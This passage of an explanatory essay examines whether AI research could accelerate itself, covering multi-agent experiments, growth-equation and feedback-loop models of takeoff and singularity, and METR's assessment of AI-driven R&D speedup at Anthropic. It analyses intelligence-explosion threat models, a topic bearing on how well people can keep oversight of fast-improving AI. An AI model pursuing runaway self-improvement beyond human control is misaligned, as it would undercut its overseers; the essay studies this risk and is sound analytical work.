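AI research contains both kinds of work. The 100 copies could read papers on 100 different topics, or test 100 settings of a training method, with little need to communicate. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra copies mostly have to wait. Specialisation would therefore speed up the laboratory until the steps that must be done in order took up most of its time.

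### What happens with hundreds of agents

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested much larger groups, ranging from 4 to 256 agents, in more than 25,000 task runs. The tasks were invented business problems, such as reviewing the security of a piece of software, and a separate language model graded the answers on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

The best arrangement was a queue in which each agent saw the finished work of those before it, chose its own role and could decline to take part. In groups of 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the queue scored 0.875, against 0.767 when one agent assigned everyone's roles. In groups of eight running a weaker model, the queue scored 0.724. When all the agents chose their roles at the same time, they scored only 0.503, partly because they duplicated one another's work. Agents in the queue could avoid this without a plan because they could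 see what was still missing.

Increasing the group size from 64 agents to 256 did not improve the answers. The score went from 0.964 to 0.967, a difference that could easily be chance, and the cost was 4.6 times as high. In the groups of 256, about 45 per cent of agents chose to do nothing. But these were the easiest tasks in the experiment, with three to five steps in a single field, and 64 agents already scored close to perfect, so we can't tell whether 256 would beat 64 on a hard research problem. Dochkina also reports no score for one agent working alone, and the graders were language models, which may prefer longer answers.

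The agents' specialisation did not last, either. Groups of eight invented 5,006 different role names during the experiment, and agents chose new roles for each task. This makes a group flexible, but an agent that is a lawyer for one task and an engineer for the next builds up no expertise. The laboratory's specialists would have to keep both their roles and their knowledge to get better at research from month to month.

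### Training copies to become different

Agents can also specialise through their weights. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, started with identical copies of a small language model and trained them on their own work:

1. Three copies, the generators, each answer a mathematics problem.
2. Three more copies, the critics, read a summary of the answers and write improved ones.
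3. The group takes the most common final answer as correct, without looking at an answer key.
4. Each generator trains on its own answers that match the group's. Each critic trains on its own successful work, including cases where it corrected a mistake.
5. The trained copies begin again with step 1.

Each copy learns from different examples, so the copies specialise. When Subramaniam and colleagues instead trained a single model on the group's answers, it stopped improving after one round and then got worse, because its solutions became less varied. The specialised group kept improving for all five rounds.

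| Share of competition mathematics problems solved | Phi-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 45.6% | 16.6% |
| Untrained copies debating | 53.4% | 18.2% |
| Specialised group after one round | 58.8% | 22.5% |
| Specialised group after five rounds | 66.0% | 28.2% |

This is the clearest evidence here that specialisation can keep self-improvement going. Specialisation addresses a known weakness of retraining a model on its own output (a), which tends to make the output less varied. The copies also trained without an outside checker, although they could still have trained on a wrong answer that most of them shared.

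The gains did not accelerate. The first round of training raised Phi-3's score 5.4 points above that of debate among untrained copies, and the next four rounds added an average of 1.8 points each. Subramaniam and colleagues also describe the method as substantially more expensive, since it trains and runs several models instead of one. They did not compare the group with a single model that had the same total computing power. The models were small and are now old, so a current model might need less help to stay varied.

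None of these experiments tests whether a team becomes better at organising itself. Each round starts with the weights trained in the previous round, but people designed the roles, the debate and the training rule, which stayed the same throughout. To test for recursive improvement, experimenters would have to let the group revise its own division of labour.

### Whether the next intelligence explosion will be social

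In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all work in a Google research team, expect groups to matter more than any individual machine. They expect intelligence to grow like a city, through billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, and think the usual picture of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong". Hanson had also compared minds with cities, to argue that many shared pieces of content matter more than one brilliant design.

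Their main argument is that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people build on what others had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what none of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand the economy that his accounts helped to run. In their view, language models continue this series because the models learn from the written record of human society.

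They also point to an earlier study of what happens inside a single model, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), in which Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others looked at models that reason at length before answering. When training rewarded models only for correct answers, their reasoning became more like a conversation between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Models first trained on text written as conversation learned reasoning faster than those first trained on monologues.

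This second argument supports the value of disagreement but is weak evidence for using many agents. If one model can usefully debate itself, a laboratory may not need to pay for several. That would help explain why Tran and Kiela's single agents did as well as teams.

The historical argument also has a gap, because primates' brains may have changed along with their societies if they became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language also required brains capable of learning it. As with the growth of human economies, we can't tell from history how much would be gained from better minds.

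Evans and colleagues could reply that today's teams of agents are a poor test of their view, because their designers have made almost no use of a century of research on how human groups succeed. This is a fair point, since Dochkina's results varied a great deal depending on how the same agents worked together, and we can learn little about a society of billions from experiments with four agents. But human groups benefit from members who have led different lives, while a million copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so better organisation would have to create some of that variety.

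Evans and colleagues also say that the intelligence explosion has in a sense already begun, in the debates inside models and in people's daily work with AI. They use the term much more loosely than Good did. They describe new forms of cooperation but don't measure whether each one makes the next arrive sooner, which matters because a society can keep adding members and institutions at a steady pace.

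They hope their view will shift policy from preventing a single superintelligence, which may never exist, to building institutions such as courts and auditors for AI agents. These could be useful however AI develops. But an intelligence explosion among many agents could still happen inside one company. The 100 copies would be a society in this sense, with specialists, critics and shared records, while a single owner controlled their weights, computers and discoveries.

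## When a reorganisation changes the speed of takeoff

If the 100 copies in the imaginary laboratory divided their work better and got 50% more research out of the same chips, every later model would arrive sooner. This would be a one-off gain unless each new generation of models also found a better way to work together. Reorganisation would then be part of a feedback loop, and its effect on takeoff could be much larger.

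### The growth equation

Many mathematical models of RSI come down to one equation:

pace of improvement = k × A^r

Here A is the level an AI system has reached on some scale, and the pace is how much A rises in a year. k represents anything that speeds up research by the same factor at every level of A, such as a larger staff or a better division of labour. The exponent r is the feedback strength, meaning that when A rises by 1 per cent, the pace rises by about r per cent.

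In his analysis for Forethought, Ord describes how the exponent r affects the growth of A. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, it rises by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. Between 0 and 1, A gains more each year but its percentage growth falls. Above 1, the percentage growth itself rises, and A becomes infinite on a particular date, called a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, must limit growth before that date.

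In an invented example, A starts at 1, k is 1 and time is in years. A reorganisation then raises k to 1.5.

| Exponent r | Without the reorganisation | With the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A is 12.3 after five years | A is 22.6 after five years |
| 1.2 | Singularity in year 5 | Singularity in year 3.3 |

In both rows, the reorganisation makes everything happen one and a half times as fast. With r at 0.5, the laboratory makes seven and a half years of progress in five. This nearly doubles A, but its growth rate still falls, from 150 per cent a year at the start to 32 per cent five years later. Without the reorganisation, it falls from 100 per cent to 29. With r at 1.2, the laboratory would reach a singularity anyway, and the reorganisation brings it forward by 20 months.

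Now suppose that better systems also organise themselves better, so that k starts at 1 and grows as A^0.6. The pace is then A^0.6 × A^0.5, or A^1.1. Because the exponent is now above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, whereas previously each took longer.

| | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reorganisation (r = 0.5) | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| One reorganisation (k rises to 1.5) | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
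| Continual reorganisation (k grows as A^0.6) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

After a single reorganisation, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before, whereas with continual reorganisation each takes about 7 per cent less time. The single reorganisation still gives the higher A for a little over a year, so early results would not reliably show which kind of gain the laboratory had made.

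For k to grow as A^0.6, reorganisation must raise it by 52 per cent whenever A doubles. This is a demanding requirement, because the laboratory needs another reorganisation as good as the first at every doubling. In the earlier example of team sizes, halving the coordination overhead raised peak output per agent by about 35 per cent. If that overhead halved whenever A doubled, the exponent would rise from 0.5 to about 0.93, and growth would still slow down.

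### More researchers or better ones

The exponent has a more concrete meaning in several recent models, which build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In these models, A is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much work a laboratory gets from a given amount of computing power. Ord shows that, if computing power stays fixed, the exponent is

r = 1 + λ − β.

The first quantity, λ (lambda), measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. It equals 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The second, β (beta), measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as much AI labour, so the laboratory in effect has twice as many researchers. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.2, which means the added researchers more than make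 up for ideas becoming harder to find.

In such a model, a reorganisation could change the exponent directly. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, which makes r 0.8. If a better way of dividing the work raised λ to 0.9, r would rise to 1.1, and a single reorganisation would have made progress speed up instead of slow down. But the new arrangement would have to keep working as the number of copies grew from hundreds to millions. Dochkina's experiments can't show whether it would, because the tasks for her largest groups were too easy.

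Ord calls the result of such a model a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the laboratory gets ever more AI researchers but they are no cleverer than before. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on raising its intelligence, and the best path presumably includes both. But he doubts that unlimited computing power would be enough for every kind of intellectual work, since more labour might not help much where nobody has a clear way to rate an answer.

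This limits what changes (c) and (d), sharing notes and specialising, could do alone. They can make 100 copies as productive as 200, but if none of the 100 can think of the next important idea, 200 may not either.

### Adding up the feedback loops

A single exponent doesn't show where the feedback comes from. Cunningham and colleagues separate the feedback into loops. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. By one measure, the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

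Their basic model has two loops. In the first, today's algorithms make the next ones easier or harder to find. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 per cent change in another. To find the total feedback strength, one multiplies the elasticities along each loop and then adds up the loops. Growth accelerates by itself if

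(first loop) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1.

Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly raises the pace of discovery by 0.4 per cent. It also raises AI capability by 0.5 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability raises the pace by 0.8 per cent. This indirect effect adds 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 per cent. The total is 0.8 per cent, less than the initial 1 per cent, so progress slows unless the laboratory keeps adding people or chips.

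Cunningham and colleagues don't treat organisation separately, but it could form a third loop. More capable AI would organise research better, which would speed up discovery. If each 1 per cent increase in capability improved organisation by 1 per cent, and that raised the pace of discovery by 0.5 per cent, the new loop would contribute 0.5 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.25. This would raise the total from 0.8 to 1.05, just past the threshold.

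The loop exists only if every link in it does. If engineers design the teams and more capable models have no effect on the design, one of the numbers is zero, which makes the product zero. The reorganisation then raises k without changing the feedback strength. An estimate of how much capability speeds up discovery may also already include the benefit of better teamwork, in which case adding a separate loop for organisation would count that benefit twice.

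A laboratory can also pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose a training run needs 50 days of one process and 50 days of another, and AI can speed up only the second. Making the second process ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 days to 55, and making it infinitely fast would save only five more days.

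Some improvements are also limited in size. Code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Many of the gains from better organisation seem to be limited in the same way. Anthropic's agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people, so removing all the waiting could make them five times as fast, but nobody could repeat the gain.

Revenue creates further loops, because a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips, data and staff. Cunningham and colleagues include these loops in a fuller version of their model, in which the added loops can push a company past the threshold even if its research loops are too weak to do so. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly. A better organised laboratory might gain more from the extra revenue than from any direct effect on its research, but its progress would then depend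 on how many chips the rest of the world could make.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough today

To estimate the feedback strength, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities.

- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year on the estimates they use, so the return is about 1.
- The effect of better algorithms on capability comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points.
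- The effect of capability on research effort is the one for which they have almost no direct evidence.

They therefore work out how large the third quantity would have to be. If tripling efficiency adds seven points, those seven points must triple research effort for the loop to sustain itself, or raise research productivity by roughly 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

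The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9 per cent a point. That is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though it may be getting closer.

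The recent return could be higher than the average. If the last eight points had brought the whole fourfold gain and the first eight none, the recent return would be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold, when one counts every part of training. Changing only that number would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9 per cent. Other evidence would raise it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort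 produces less progress than the calculation assumes. The calibration is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for deciding whether an acceleration has begun.

Some of the fourfold productivity gain probably came from better scaffolds and working methods, and would have appeared even with the same model. If better models doubled productivity and these changes doubled it again, the models would have contributed only about 4 per cent a point. The second doubling belongs in the loop if more capable models made the new methods possible, but not if staff just learned to use the tools.

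An experiment could separate the effect of a new model from that of a new scaffold and working methods. A company could give some teams only the new model, others only the new scaffold and methods, others both, and others neither, then compare the four groups. Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar experiment in which each team would get random amounts of labour and computing power, but note that it would be expensive.

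### Why the time per generation matters

The growth equation assumes that each gain takes effect immediately, but a laboratory has to design, train and test a model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

He illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the researchers have completed infinitely many doublings. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because a factory needs that long to make new chips. Once the researchers reach that limit, they can complete only four doublings a year,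 and A never becomes infinite.

In Ord's model, a singularity requires A to grow without limit and generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Each generation can add less to A than the one before. But if generation times can't fall below some fixed minimum above zero, there is no singularity, even if A is squared every generation.

The singularity dates in the invented example assume that the laboratory can put its gains to use immediately. With r at 1.2 and k at 1.5, the equation gives a singularity after three years and four months. If the same laboratory can only put its gains to use every six months, A is about 200 after three and a half years. Growth is still very fast and keeps accelerating, but there is no singularity. Ord argues that we should by default expect a strong feedback loop to produce this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential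 but never infinite.

A team of agents can reorganise its notes or roles in minutes, while a new training method may take months to produce gains and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. But Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soonest. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold around an unchanged model might gain something, but he thinks this is very unlikely to lead to takeoff. The levelling off in Hyperagents fits this expectation, and a laboratory would still have to wait for its next model however often it reorganised.

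Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through stages. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace human researchers set. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth speeds up. Once they can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off. Reorganisation could matter most while generations are getting shorter, by removing delays between one model and the next.

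Ord doesn't find the lack of a singularity reassuring. If research became ten times as fast because of AI and then stayed at that speed, the world would go through a decade of AI progress every year. A large enough one-off gain can therefore be dangerous.

He also warns against relying too much on measurements of feedback strength. A value above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 is some evidence against one, but the outcome depends on how the feedback behaves at levels of A that nobody has reached. A 9 per cent estimate is therefore a weak basis for forecasting takeoff.

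### A reproduction number for improvements

Epidemiologists ask how many people each infected person infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks much the same about improvements to AI. His reproduction number is

R = χa / σ.

Here, a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that increase that gets through testing, review and training into the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress becomes harder. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

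Without delays, and with these quantities constant, R above 1 is equivalent to an exponent above 1 in the growth equation. The baseline productivity of research, which plays the role of k, does not appear in the formula. Burtsev concludes that a laboratory can make rapid progress without self-amplification, for example by hiring more people. It can also pass the critical point well before anyone notices progress accelerating, because amplification may be very slow at first.

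A reorganisation can affect either the baseline or the reproduction number, R. Suppose a is 0.6, σ is 0.4 and half of the potential gain reaches the next model, so that R is 0.75. If the laboratory reorganises so that each copy runs 50 per cent more experiments, progress speeds up but R stays the same. If it instead improves how it checks and combines results, so that 90 per cent of the potential gain reaches the next model, R rises to 1.35. Only the second reorganisation would matter for takeoff, because it raises R above 1.

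The length of the cycle still limits the speed of amplification. If R is 1.5 and a new generation takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most half every six months, however much research the laboratory does. The process can also stop. Burtsev shows that if a research approach has a limit, R falls towards zero as the laboratory nears it, unless a major new idea moves the limit.

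His model also applies to groups of laboratories. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 alone, but each benefits from the other's discoveries with a strength of 0.4. Together they have an R of 1.1, so improvements that would fade within either company grow as they pass between the two. Publishing results or sharing tools is also a kind of reorganisation, and it might take the whole industry past a threshold that no company had crossed. Sharing, which Hanson had expected to prevent one project from pulling ahead, does not prevent an explosion in this model and could even cause one.

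These results come from a mathematical model, and Burtsev chose the numbers in his scenarios to illustrate it. Nobody has estimated R for a real laboratory. Measuring it would require knowing how much of each AI model's contribution to research carries over to the next model, and companies don't publish that.

### Whether friction keeps improvement "lossy"

Lambert's argument for "lossy self-improvement" is a useful check on all these models because each kind of friction he describes has a counterpart in the equations. Narrow automation produces growth spurts that end when the work that isn't automated becomes the bottleneck. Duplicated work lowers λ. Waiting for people to allocate computing power lengthens each generation and may reduce the share of gains carried into the next.

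His argument is strongest if friction grows with the size of the effort. If duplication always wastes half of the copies' work, k halves, which delays the singularity from year 5 to year 10 in the invented example with r at 1.2 but doesn't prevent it. If duplication instead gets worse as the number of copies grows, it lowers the exponent and could prevent acceleration. Identical copies that read the same notes may well have this problem.

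But a loop can lose much of its potential gain and still amplify itself. Lambert requires the loop to run without losing efficiency, which is a stricter condition than in any of these models. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory could lose half of every potential gain and still have an R above 1, as long as the other half outweighed the rising difficulty of research. Friction alone therefore doesn't show whether a laboratory's R is above or below 1.

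A laboratory can also work on reducing friction. If the copies learn to avoid duplicating experiments, or earn enough trust that people approve their requests faster, the losses shrink. Lambert could reply that these are one-off gains and that new bottlenecks will appear, as they have in other industries. Cunningham and colleagues note that research in fields from farming to semiconductors has needed more and more effort to keep growth steady. AI differs from those fields because its product can do research. That might matter a great deal, but the history is a good reason not to assume that the losses will disappear.

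### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how fast AI R&D is accelerating at a leading company. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on its models, including unreleased ones, and interviewed about 15 staff. The blogger thezvi quotes the main conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

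METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is highly uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

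Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it treats the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration confined to such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further caution that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

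METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these polls very little weight because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

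Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted evidence that it said could help other developers go faster. It also withheld some of the most sensitive information from METR. Outside researchers still saw far more than the public can, and they reached a higher estimate than some of them had expected.

If the figures are right, AI is already an important cause of faster AI progress at Anthropic, but they do not establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress speeds up with inputs such as training compute held fixed. METR ruled out an acceleration in training compute, but training compute was still growing. Anthropic may also have been running far more AI agents on its research, which would add labour without making each agent a better researcher.

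A comparison of two periods also can't separate a rise in k from a rise in r. Suppose the index rose by 10 points in the earlier year and 19 in the later one. If it rises by 19 again next year, Anthropic has had a large one-off gain. If it rises by 36 while other inputs grow no faster than before, strong feedback becomes a much better explanation. The public evidence on organisation is even weaker, because it doesn't separate the benefit of better models from that of better tools and working methods.

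This matters for the most alarming readings of the report. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the extrapolation to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, so such an outcome remains possible. But it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work and has little confidence in that finding.

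### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

Anthropic had published smaller numbers. In September 2026, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. According to Infobae, METR attributes the gap between that figure and METR's estimate of 1.9 to newer models that METR included and Anthropic had not released. If progress is speeding up, an estimate that leaves out the latest models will be too low.

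Anthropic also applies a different standard to itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The policy defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

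METR compared the latest year with an ordinary earlier period, while Anthropic's threshold refers to its fastest earlier period, which makes a doubling harder to reach. The threshold also concerns overall progress, whereas METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. Whether Anthropic meets the threshold also depends on how AI's share is counted. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone accounts for a speedup of about 1.7 times. That falls short if AI must have caused a full doubling, but Anthropic is borderline if AI need only be the main cause of a doubling.

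In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company already has. Both positions are reasonable given METR's range of 1.3 to 3, and the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

METR has been more critical of how Anthropic argued its case. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an earlier risk report was weak evidence, and that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but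 found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to say by how much. He also defended the redactions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where it stands against the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement.
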